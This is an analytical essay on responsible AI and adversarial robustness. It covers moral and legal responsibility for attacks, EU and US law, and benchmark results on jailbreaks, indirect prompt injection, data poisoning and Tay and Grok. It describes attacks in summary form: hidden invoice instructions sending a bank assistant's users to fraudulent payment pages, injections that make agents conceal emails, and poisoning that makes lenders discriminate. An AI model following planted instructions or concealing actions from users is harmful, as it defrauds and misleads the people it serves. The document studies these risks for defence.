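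*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) offers a more workable rule for civilian AI that is used in armed conflict. Developers bear some responsibility for uses they could reasonably foresee, even unwanted ones, but they may be absolved if they took active steps to make those uses less likely. By that rule, a bank that blocked obvious requests for scam messages and watched for abuse may have done enough, even though one customer still obtained one.

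What the assistant added also matters. Bazargan-Forward counts someone as enabling a harm only if it would not have happened without them, and sets aside cases where it would have happened anyway. If the customer could have got equally good messages from a free chatbot, the bank's weak safeguards made little difference to the neighbour. But if the jailbroken assistant disclosed the neighbour's balance and recent payments, the bank supplied something the customer could not easily have found elsewhere.

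Finally, suppose a customer jailbreaks the assistant to get share tips that the bank had told it not to give, and loses money on them. This customer worked to get past a safeguard and was not tricked. Miller and colleagues discuss a fatal crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky, and note that the Tesla's driver had opted in to the technology but the lorry's driver had not. The crash wasn't an attack, but consent matters in a similar way here. The bank has done this customer little or no wrong, so the objection succeeds here.

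A user who talks a chatbot out of its safeguards accepts the consequences only if they understand the risk. A child, or an adult in a mental health crisis, has not accepted them in the way an amateur investor seeking share tips has. The wording that gets one customer share tips may get another customer something to use against a neighbour, so a bank can't ignore a jailbreak just because the first person to find it was harmless. For the same reason, an attack success rate that counts rude poems together with fraud is a poor guide to whether the makers acted responsibly.

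### Fire safety and uptime

If the test for responsible AI is reasonable care against foreseeable harm, the term covers a great deal. A fire in the server room is foreseeable, and so is an outage on the day a customer urgently needs to make a payment. By the same reasoning, responsible AI could require sprinklers and spare servers, and the term would then mean nothing more than running a company well.

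Some people already use the term almost that broadly. PostQuantum's *Full Stack of AI Concerns*, a practitioner's blog post, counts a system's ecological footprint and unequal access to technology as part of responsible AI.

The objection is right that the argument is too broad to decide what belongs in a responsible AI programme. It would also bring in uptime and fire safety, since a hospital acts irresponsibly if it lets its AI triage tool go down every weekend or ignores its fire alarms. Deciding which harms the programme should cover requires a further premise. A sensible one is that it should cover harms that arise from how AI systems work and that people who know nothing about AI would probably miss.

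If a responsible AI programme covers risks specific to AI, then adversarial examples, data poisoning and jailbreaks belong in it. So does prompt injection, which works because of how language models read text and which a general safety inspection will not find. A server fire falls outside because the risk is the same whether the servers run a chatbot or the payroll. A stolen laptop or a weak office password mostly falls outside too, as does uptime unless something about the model causes the outages.

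The case for including fairness in a responsible AI programme depends on the same premise. Companies had duties not to discriminate long before they used AI, but fairness belongs in the programme because models can discriminate in ways that a personnel department would not notice. Anyone who accepts that reason has to explain why it doesn't also apply to instructions hidden in an invoice.

### How much care is enough?

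A system is not responsible if a foreseeable attacker can turn it against people who have not knowingly accepted the risk, and if its makers or operators failed to take precautions that a reasonable organisation in their position would have taken. Those precautions include limiting what the system can do, or not releasing it. Being open to manipulation is not enough on its own to make a system irresponsible.

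The threshold for adequate care depends on the circumstances. A bank should take more care with an assistant that moves money than with one that recites opening hours. The threshold also rises over time, because nobody can call a kind of attack unforeseeable once it has become public. Miller and colleagues make a related criticism of Microsoft. They argue that withdrawing Tay within a day was a reaction, and that staff could have kept the offensive messages from the public by watching the bot closely from the start.

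Suppose the bank had tested its assistant with doctored documents, restricted the links it could show, and watched for suspicious payments, but a fraudster still found a method that nobody had thought of. The customer would have lost just as much money, and the bank might still owe compensation, but it would not have been irresponsible. It would become irresponsible if it read the incident report and left the assistant running unchanged.

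The obvious weakness of this standard is that "reasonable" is hard to define precisely, as *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* admits. *Responsibility for the Harm and Risk of Security Flaws* (2011) describes responsibility for insecure software as controversial and notes that one has to consider the incentives of vendors and of the companies that adopt their products. The law doesn't settle the standard either, because a company may owe its customers more than a court would enforce. American tort law, for instance, does not generally make developers pay for economic losses caused by bad code, as Musser (2025) explains in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*. But people apply vague standards of care to doctors and builders every day, and they usually agree about the bad cases. A bank that gave its assistant access to payments and never tested it with a hostile document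 would be one such case.

High fairness cannot make up for falling below the robustness threshold. Equal error rates across groups do not help the customer who paid the fraudster. An assistant that any fraudster could turn against any customer might score perfectly on fairness, because it would expose everyone equally. This is a reason to distrust any average of fairness and robustness scores. Robustness cannot make up for unfairness either, since a loan model that nobody can hack may still turn away good payers because of their group.

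Above the threshold, organisations can trade some robustness for other things, and the threshold itself depends partly on how useful the system is. A remote clinic without a doctor might reasonably use a diagnostic tool that a determined attacker could fool, if the tool is accurate, attacks are unlikely and the alternative is no diagnosis. The same patients bear the risk and get the diagnosis. The bank has a weaker justification, because its customers could pay their invoices before it had an assistant.

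## Does the law hold makers responsible when their systems are attacked?

The law only partly holds makers responsible when their systems are attacked. The European Union imposes several duties to protect AI systems from attackers, but the broadest does not start until December 2027 and will probably never cover the bank's assistant. The United States imposes no general duty of this kind, and its courts have rarely ruled on what reasonable security requires.

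### Accuracy, attacks and bias in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 applies many of its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that lenders, employers and police use for certain decisions, or that keep a medical device safe. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the Act outlines ethical principles and turns some of them into binding requirements for these systems. These requirements include resistance to attack.

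According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. The article uses "robustness" to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and engineers may use backups to achieve it. Adversarial robustness comes mostly under cybersecurity, which requires systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers (the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name) must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

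The article does not mention prompt injection, but a command hidden in an invoice is fairly clearly an input designed to make the model err. Jailbreaks are harder to classify because a provider could argue that its own customer is not an unauthorised third party, and a regulator could reply that nobody authorised the customer to bypass the safeguards.

Article 10 is the main provision on bias. As amended in July 2026, it requires providers to examine their training and testing data for biases likely to endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page. Providers must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The article doesn't specify a fairness metric, so a lender still has to choose between statistical parity and equalized odds. Article 15 mentions bias only once,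 for systems that keep learning after release and may learn from their own biased outputs.

The Act therefore groups resistance to attack with accuracy, as the 2019 Ethics Guidelines did, and deals with fairness separately. But a provider owes both duties for the same system, and meeting one does not excuse a failure in the other. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, lists bias, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack together as "specific risks inherent to AI systems". This supports the view that a responsible AI programme should cover both bias and prompt injection because both arise from how AI works.

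The Act treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity less equally in its rules on measurement. Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but does not mention cybersecurity by name.

The AI Act lets companies divide the work among teams. Some high-risk systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. If such a system meets that law's essential requirements, the Omnibus treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the maker's formal declaration covers them. A company's ordinary security department could therefore do much of the work the AI Act requires to protect systems against attacks.

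### When the high-risk duties apply

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

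Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. Without a standard on cybersecurity, each provider has to judge for itself how much resistance to attack is "appropriate".

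Credit assessment is one of the Annex III uses, as the National Law Review notes, so a bank's loan model will come under both Article 10 and Article 15. The bank's assistant, which answers questions about accounts and reads documents, is probably not a high-risk use, in which case neither article will ever apply to it. The bank does have to tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot, a duty that took effect in August 2026 (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). But it could meet that duty even if an attacker made the assistant send customers to a fraudulent payment page.

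Other rules fill some of this gap. The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack, but the aim is to reduce large-scale "systemic" risks, not to protect one bank's payment links. EU banks must also manage their information technology risks under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. That duty is general enough to cover the assistant, but the law has no specific rule on prompt injection.

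### A ban that takes account of jailbreaks

A new part of the AI Act comes much closer to holding makers responsible for what attackers do. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban is not limited to high-risk systems, and it covers some systems whose makers never intended them to generate such material.

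Under the European Union's Omnibus, a provider may not release a system if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The provider must account for foreseeable misuse. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, this includes foreseeable ways of getting round the safeguards. A jailbreak that anyone could type is therefore partly the provider's responsibility, even though the user commits the abuse.

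Under the recitals, safeguards need not be perfect; they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. If someone still gets past them, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. The ban does not apply to an unintended result that requires "significant technical modification", so it presumably does not cover what a model produces after a user retrains it to remove its safeguards.

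This is close to the moral standard of reasonable care against foreseeable attackers, but it covers only one kind of harm.

### Product liability

A regulator's fine does not repay victims, but the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets them claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so as of early December 2026 it does not cover any products yet. The 1985 directive will continue to govern older products.

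The European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly counts software as a product. Its recitals extend this to software that runs in the cloud and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The bank might also count as a manufacturer, since the definition includes anyone who has a product made and puts their own name on it.

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than "a person is entitled to expect". Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". Weak security can therefore help make a product defective, but the directive does not make every successful attack proof of a defect.

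The directive also keeps the maker's liability to the victim the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Suppose a hacker exploits a flaw in an AI heating controller and starts a fire. If the flaw makes the controller defective, the manufacturer still owes the victims full compensation for the damage the directive covers. National law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money from the hacker afterwards. Bazargan-Forward reached a similar conclusion about the worker who left the keys in the bulldozer.

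Courts may reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault. Someone who jailbreaks their own heating controller and floods the kitchen would have a weaker claim than the family in the fire. Similarly, the customer who jailbroke the bank's assistant for share tips had a weaker moral complaint.

A maker can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This would be hard for prompt injection, because security agencies and AI companies discuss it openly. The lack of a complete fix would not help, since the defence concerns whether the defect could be discovered. A stronger argument would be that the product was not defective, because nobody is entitled to expect an assistant to resist every attack. Courts have not yet decided how far that argument goes under the new rules, but it would be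 weak if the maker had left out a cheap precaution such as a link filter.

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage, courts must presume a defect unless the maker shows otherwise. Once Article 15 applies, a breach of it might trigger this presumption. A maker that can still update its software is also liable for defects caused by a lack of necessary safety updates.

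The directive probably does not cover the bank customer's loss. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Under its recitals, "pure economic loss" does not trigger liability by itself. Money sent to a fraudster is probably such a loss, because nobody has damaged the customer's body, belongings or data. If the hidden text had instead made the assistant delete the only copies of the customer's family records, the customer might have had a claim.

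The same recital excludes discrimination and privacy violations, so an applicant turned away by a biased loan model cannot use the directive either. Both the applicant and the defrauded customer may still have claims under other laws, such as contract or equal treatment law.

### American liability and the FTC

In the United States, a maker's liability may depend on whether it tried to prevent misuse. Qi and colleagues compare two companies. The first has no safeguards, and a court could hold it liable if its model fails and someone is harmed. The second follows best practice, but users bypass its safeguards with an attack and use the model to cause harm. The users' actions may then break the causal link between the company and the harm.

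This argument gives companies a reason to build good safeguards. It is weaker for the bank, because in the invoice case the user bypassed nothing and the bank had no safeguard against doctored documents. The bank could still argue that the fraudster's crime broke the causal link between its own conduct and the loss. But the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, holds that a third party's crime does not excuse a person whose conduct was careless because such a crime was likely.

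A court would need some idea of what careful AI security looks like before it could call the bank careless. The legal scholar Selbst wrote in 2020, in a passage that Qi and colleagues quote, that it was "unclear what a reasonableness standard should or would look like" in this area. Qi and colleagues point out that the lack of a settled practice helps defendants, because a company then has none to violate. It would be bad if an industry could avoid liability by never agreeing on how to protect people.

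By 2023, almost no American case had produced a clear ruling on liability for security failings of any kind, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a workshop of lawyers, researchers and officials. Claimants struggled to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that the law let them recover purely economic losses, or that the company had not disclaimed its warranties. In federal courts, many also failed to show standing to sue. The workshop's participants did not think they understood the law well enough to call for a comprehensive statute.

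Makers now have a harder time arguing that there is no established practice for defending AI systems against attack. Public bodies such as NIST and Britain's NCSC have published guidance that describes the main attacks and recommends precautions, and a court could use it as evidence of what a careful company would do. However, the guidance does not bind American companies.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has also become more active. According to Musser and colleagues, the FTC has long claimed that its power over unfair and deceptive practices covers companies that fail to take "reasonable" steps to secure customer data. They thought the FTC might treat vulnerable AI systems the same way, or accuse a company of deception if it advertised a model as robust despite foreseeable weaknesses. But they called the FTC's authority over unfair security practices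 uncertain.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed a consumer protection investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

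These demands show that the FTC thinks its existing powers may cover AI safety failures, but they do not establish what counts as reasonable AI security, because a subpoena is only a demand for evidence. The FTC also has no general power over banks, which answer to other regulators. It could investigate the company that supplied the assistant's model, but probably not the bank that connected the model to customers' invoices.

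### Laws on discrimination and laws on severe risks

Some laws cover only unfairness. Musser and colleagues observed in 2023 that much of the policy attention on AI had gone to bias and discrimination, and that several federal agencies had issued guidance on how civil rights law applies to AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, forbids lenders to discriminate, whether or not they use AI. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit. The audit checks for a form of statistical parity by comparing selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. It would not reveal that applicants could reach the top of the list by hiding instructions in their CVs.

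Other recent state laws concern severe risks and largely leave discrimination to other statutes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

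Resistance to attack matters under these laws when an attack could lead to a disaster, for instance if a jailbreak helped someone build a weapon. Invoice fraud does far less damage. If a fraudster took $2,000 from each of 1,000 customers, the total would be $2 million, or 0.2% of California's damage threshold. The fraud isn't discriminatory either, so neither kind of law covers it. The bank is also not a frontier developer, so these statutes wouldn't apply to it even if the fraud were much larger.

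A law that covers only equal treatment or only disaster prevention can still be sensible, because the two call for different evidence and legislators may have good reasons to act on one problem at a time. But a company that defines responsible AI as legal compliance will miss whatever the law leaves out. If it operates only where the law covers discrimination but not attacks, it may never test for attacks.

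### Legal duties and moral responsibility

The bank could launch its assistant with the invoice weakness and still comply with the AI Act, but compliance would not show that it had behaved responsibly. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready, not because attacks had become less foreseeable or less harmful. The Product Liability Directive excludes stolen money, but that doesn't mean the loss is harmless, since the same sentence excludes discrimination, which few people would call harmless.

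The directive requires compensation even without fault, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution may still have to pay for a defect. Liability is therefore weak evidence that a maker was irresponsible. There are good reasons for the rule, since the maker can spread the cost over all its customers and the victim cannot.

Laws are better evidence of what people can reasonably expect of makers. The ban on abusive imagery requires providers to anticipate foreseeable ways around their safeguards, which makes it hard to argue that attacks are solely the attacker's fault. A published duty also gives companies notice before it becomes enforceable. A bank that waits until December 2027 to test its loan model against attackers may be acting lawfully, but it has known about the risk since at least 2024, when the EU wrote it into Article 15.

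## Do good fairness and safety scores hold up under attack?

Good safety scores usually fall under attack. When researchers test the same systems on the same requests with and without an attacker, nearly every system does worse when attacked, although some recent models are far harder to break than others. There is much less evidence about fairness scores, and most of it comes from older models or laboratory data.

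### AILuminate with and without jailbreaks

The most direct comparison comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds standard tests for AI. Its AILuminate benchmark tests a system with requests from 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate and privacy, and measures the share of safe answers. In October 2025 MLCommons added a draft test of jailbreaks, which Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate Security*.

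Researchers put 1,200 requests to 39 text systems, first as written and then as rewritten by a program, which applied each of several publicly known jailbreak tactics to every request. The same AI model judged all the answers. On average, 79.89% of answers were safe without an attack and 60.07% with one, so the share of unsafe answers roughly doubled, from 20% to 40%.

MLCommons converts these scores into grades by comparing each system with a reference model. Stanford HAI notes that most of the systems were "good" or "very good" in normal use. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that 35 of the 39 received a lower grade under attack. Of those, 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two, including five that went from "good" to "poor". Under attack, no system scored better than it did in normal use, and none earned a grade above "good".

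MLCommons' grades are more generous than they sound. A system can be graded "good" even if 23% of its answers in the test are unsafe. All the requests in the test are hazardous, so ordinary users would see unsafe answers much less often. But a bank that saw "good" in a supplier's brochure would probably not guess that the grade allows so many unsafe answers to hazardous requests.

The size of the fall is uncertain because the AI judge makes mistakes. Goel and colleagues tested the judge on 921 items with known verdicts, which they had altered with the same attack tactics. It passed 17.1% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. At those rates, even a system that never gave an unsafe answer would score only about 70%. Since the average score without an attack was almost 80%, the judge probably makes fewer mistakes on ordinary answers than on answers to attacks. Some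 of the 20-point fall may therefore come from the judge's errors. Goel and colleagues consider the judge too inaccurate for a finished benchmark but consistent enough to grade systems.

The sample is also limited to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and MLCommons withheld their names. The bank therefore can't learn from the results how a particular model would do, or how well the leading closed models resist the same tactics. MLCommons acknowledges that the test covers only English and single exchanges. In a smaller trial of five systems that read images as well as text, the overall score fell from 83.25% to 57.98% under attack, but the trial used only two tactics, and one of the five systems did better under attack.

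In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons said it planned to release a full version of its jailbreak benchmark in early 2026, with a more accurate judge and public rankings. Its website still describes the benchmark as a draft release.

### HELM Safety

Models score much higher on HELM Safety, a suite of tests from Stanford. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) launched it with five benchmarks covering six kinds of risk, including discrimination and fraud, and tested 24 models. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 average between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. Stanford HAI suspects that the benchmarks are now too coarse to distinguish the leading models.

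The 35-point gap between 0.95 on HELM and 60% on AILuminate doesn't measure the effect of an attacker, because the two suites use different models, questions and scoring. HELM also includes attacks, since one of its five benchmarks consists of conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour. But those people wrote their messages for earlier models and, unlike a real attacker, can't change them when a new model refuses.

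### Attacks on agents

AILuminate's hypothetical attackers are users who want something the system should not give them. The bank's customer is in more danger from indirect prompt injection, in which a stranger plants the instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of that threat, which was run as a contest. Most of the lead researchers work for Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, and they designed the contest with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI developers.

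Each of the 41 scenarios gave an AI agent an ordinary job, such as checking a user's email, and let a contestant write one piece of the material the agent would read. Contestants had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, keep its reply to the user from revealing the attack. In one scenario, a successful attack made the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would have seen a normal summary and missed the deadline.

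The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several employees of the tested companies helped write the study, a possible conflict of interest, but the contestants did not know which model they were attacking. Most recent models score within eight points of one another on HELM, while attack success rates in this contest differed 17-fold among models from about the same period. The more capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all.

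An attack success rate of 0.5% can still be a problem because attackers can try again. On a different Gray Swan test that used very strong attacks, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. A fraudster can also send one doctored invoice to many people. If 10,000 customers uploaded it and the attack worked 0.5% of the time, about 50 would see the fraudulent payment page.

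Newer models do better on some tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, which fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. The lowest rate for any other company's model was 16.5%. OpenAI's models barely improved, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

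According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI was reporting by October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions but only 97.13% of indirect ones. That is about one failure in 10,000 direct attempts and nearly three in 100 indirect ones. The invoice trick is an indirect attempt.

Other tests give much bleaker results. Cohen and Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, tested eight leading models as business agents in 147 scenarios with an attacker, and every model failed in most of them. Their employer, Alice, is a commercial AI safety company with some interest in alarming results, but the contrast with the contests probably has more to do with how each study defines an attempt and a failure. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* complains that every lab has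 devised its own measure. How far attack success rates can be compared is a difficult measurement question.

### Are defences improving?

Defences are improving at some companies, but unevenly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI found "universal" jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But finding one that worked for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. This is better evidence of progress than two contests with different rules, because it measures the effort an attacker needs. It covers only two models and one category of harm, which developers guard against with special care, so a bank shouldn't assume that resistance to invoice fraud has grown as much.

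Companies still differ widely in how well their models resist attack. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a July 2026 comparison, the research group FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers estimated that an attacker could spend $14,000 without finding a universal jailbreak for either. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, and only $24 in the area where Grok was weakest. Every successful attack was of a known type for which a defence already exists. The testers drew up a minimum standard entirely from defences that developers already use, so companies can hardly blame weak results on a lack of known defences.

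Later tests also found wide differences between models. In a November 2026 contest with 24 models, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

A model's resistance to one kind of attack may also be a poor predictor of its resistance to another. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks on 15 models with attacks that unfold over a conversation. The success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro when attackers could continue the conversation. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the rate was 35 points lower in conversation. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in reporting weaknesses, but the Nova Lite result does little to serve that interest.

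In four covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused at first and then gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks, according to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026). Four tests are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that recording only a model's first refusal can be misleading.

Open-weight models pose a further problem because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that it might not survive such retraining.

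### Bias under attack

AILuminate offers some evidence on fairness because one of its 12 categories is hate. Without an attack, the 39 systems gave safe answers on hate 88.90% of the time, their best result in any category. Under attack, that rate fell to 63.19%, the largest drop in any category, and the share of unsafe answers more than tripled. Developers seem to have trained these models hard against hateful output, but common jailbreaks undid much of the effect of that training.

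Hateful output is not the same as unfair treatment, though. A model's willingness to write a hateful joke on request doesn't show whether it would turn away loan applicants from one group who would have repaid. HELM's bias benchmark, BBQ, comes closer to testing fairness. Its questions are about people from different groups, and often don't include enough information to answer them. The benchmark measures whether the model falls back on a stereotype when nobody is trying to make it do so.

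An early experiment, *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen et al., 2023), tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would agree with a series of stereotypes. Both models rejected most of them under ordinary instructions, but could be led to agree by instructions written to mislead them. GPT-4 was the more vulnerable, perhaps because it followed instructions more closely. It usually did better on standard tests, so a buyer who relied on those would have chosen the model that was easier to mislead.

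However, the attacker in that experiment had a big advantage, because the misleading text was in the system prompt, where a developer tells the model how to behave. A bank's customers can't normally write there. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models* (2025), Cantini and colleagues instead applied jailbreaks to requests designed to draw out bias. They found that no model was fully robust, that some small models did better than larger ones, and that biases about age and disability were among the most prominent.

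Few comparable results exist for the models of late 2026. A safety index launched on 1 December 2026 adds an adversarial test to four public ones, but Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index deliberately omits bias for now because the correct response is a matter of judgement. That is a fair reason to leave bias out of a single score, but it means that buyers can learn how often a model under attack refuses to help with a weapon, and not whether the same attacks change how it treats different groups.

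Attackers can also make a system unfair without making it say anything offensive. Some job applicants have hidden text in their CVs to make a language model overrate them. If the trick works, an honest applicant loses a place on the shortlist to someone less qualified. The employer's shortlisting rates for men and women might not change, because both groups can include cheats and honest applicants.

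### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning can make a classifier discriminate while its overall accuracy hardly changes. Suppose a lender's model judges 10,000 applicants, of whom 500 belong to a minority, and is right about 90% of each group. Someone then tampers with the training data so that the model is right about only 60% of the minority, which quadruples that group's error rate from 10% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, to 88.5%, and the lender might attribute the drop to an unusual year.

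*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski and colleagues, 2021) showed in experiments that an attacker could damage a model's performance on a chosen part of the population and leave it largely unchanged for everyone else. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) tested an attack on fairness itself, which calculated the false training examples that would do most to make a classifier treat two groups differently. The attack worked even when the attacker could not see the classifier and had to design the examples using a substitute model.

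A lender that measured error rates by group on clean data would catch the attack in the invented example, but it might miss the attack if its test data came from the same tampered source. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020), by Chang and colleagues, describes a related problem with models trained to satisfy a fairness rule. An attacker who controlled some of the training data could widen the gap between groups on new cases while the model still satisfied the rule on its training data.

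These experiments used fairly small classifiers, and the attackers often knew a lot about the data. None of them shows that anyone has poisoned a model in use at a lender in order to discriminate, and it isn't obvious who would want to. A fraudster has a clearer motive for sending false invoices. Still, the bank's loan model is the kind of system attacked in these experiments, and its equal error rates can be trusted only if the data behind them can be.

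### Tay and Grok

After an AI system fails in public, it can be hard to tell whether users manipulated it or its makers designed it badly. Researchers don't have this problem in the laboratory, because they carry out the attacks themselves.

Microsoft blamed the racist messages its chatbot Tay posted in 2016 on a coordinated attack. Hostile users were certainly involved, and some of the worst messages were ones they had told Tay to repeat. But letting a chatbot repeat strangers' words in public is a design decision, and Microsoft admitted that it had overlooked this kind of abuse. In its defence, the company pointed to XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that millions of people in China were using without such a scandal. The comparison suggests that the users mattered, but it could equally suggest that Microsoft should not have expected Twitter users to behave like XiaoIce's users in China.

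Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a comparable failure in July 2025. It posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users and too eager to please, which left it open to manipulation. A few days later xAI apologised and blamed an update it had made, which was live for about 16 hours. The company said the update's instructions led Grok to echo the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones, and told it not to be afraid of offending people.

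Both explanations can be true, because provocative posts gave Grok material to echo and the instructions made it more likely to echo them. But X had much the same users in the week before the update, so the update better explains why the trouble started when it did. Tay was new, so it offers no such comparison.

xAI also said that the fault lay outside the underlying language model. If so, a bias test of that model could have given an excellent score throughout those 16 hours. The bank faces the same difficulty, since it adds its own instructions, documents and tools to a model that someone else has tested. It would need to test the finished assistant, and to do so again after each change.

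Such incidents are often both attacks and design faults. A security department that looked only for hostile users would find many in both cases, and might leave the design unchanged.

### How common is the harm outside tests?

Nobody knows how often attacks on AI systems harm people outside tests. One of the best-documented cases, EchoLeak, was a near miss. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. Cross reports that an attacker could have used indirect prompt injection to extract data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2025 and said it had affected no customers. The case shows that the weakness existed in a widely used product, which a laboratory test can't show, but it isn't evidence that anyone was harmed.

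The hidden payment instructions that Zscaler found on websites are evidence that criminals are attempting these attacks, but not of how often they succeed. General records of AI incidents do not answer that question either. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, but those totals do not separate attacks from accidents and poor design. The database also relies heavily on English-language news, and journalists are more likely to hear about a chatbot that praises Hitler than about a customer who paid the wrong invoice.

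Contest results could overstate or understate how often real attacks succeed. Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound for attacks of the kind they tested, because contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually have to guess. But contestants had only one turn with the agent in each attempt, while a criminal may have months. The attacks were also meant to leave no trace in the agent's reply, so victims of similar real attacks might never notice or report them.

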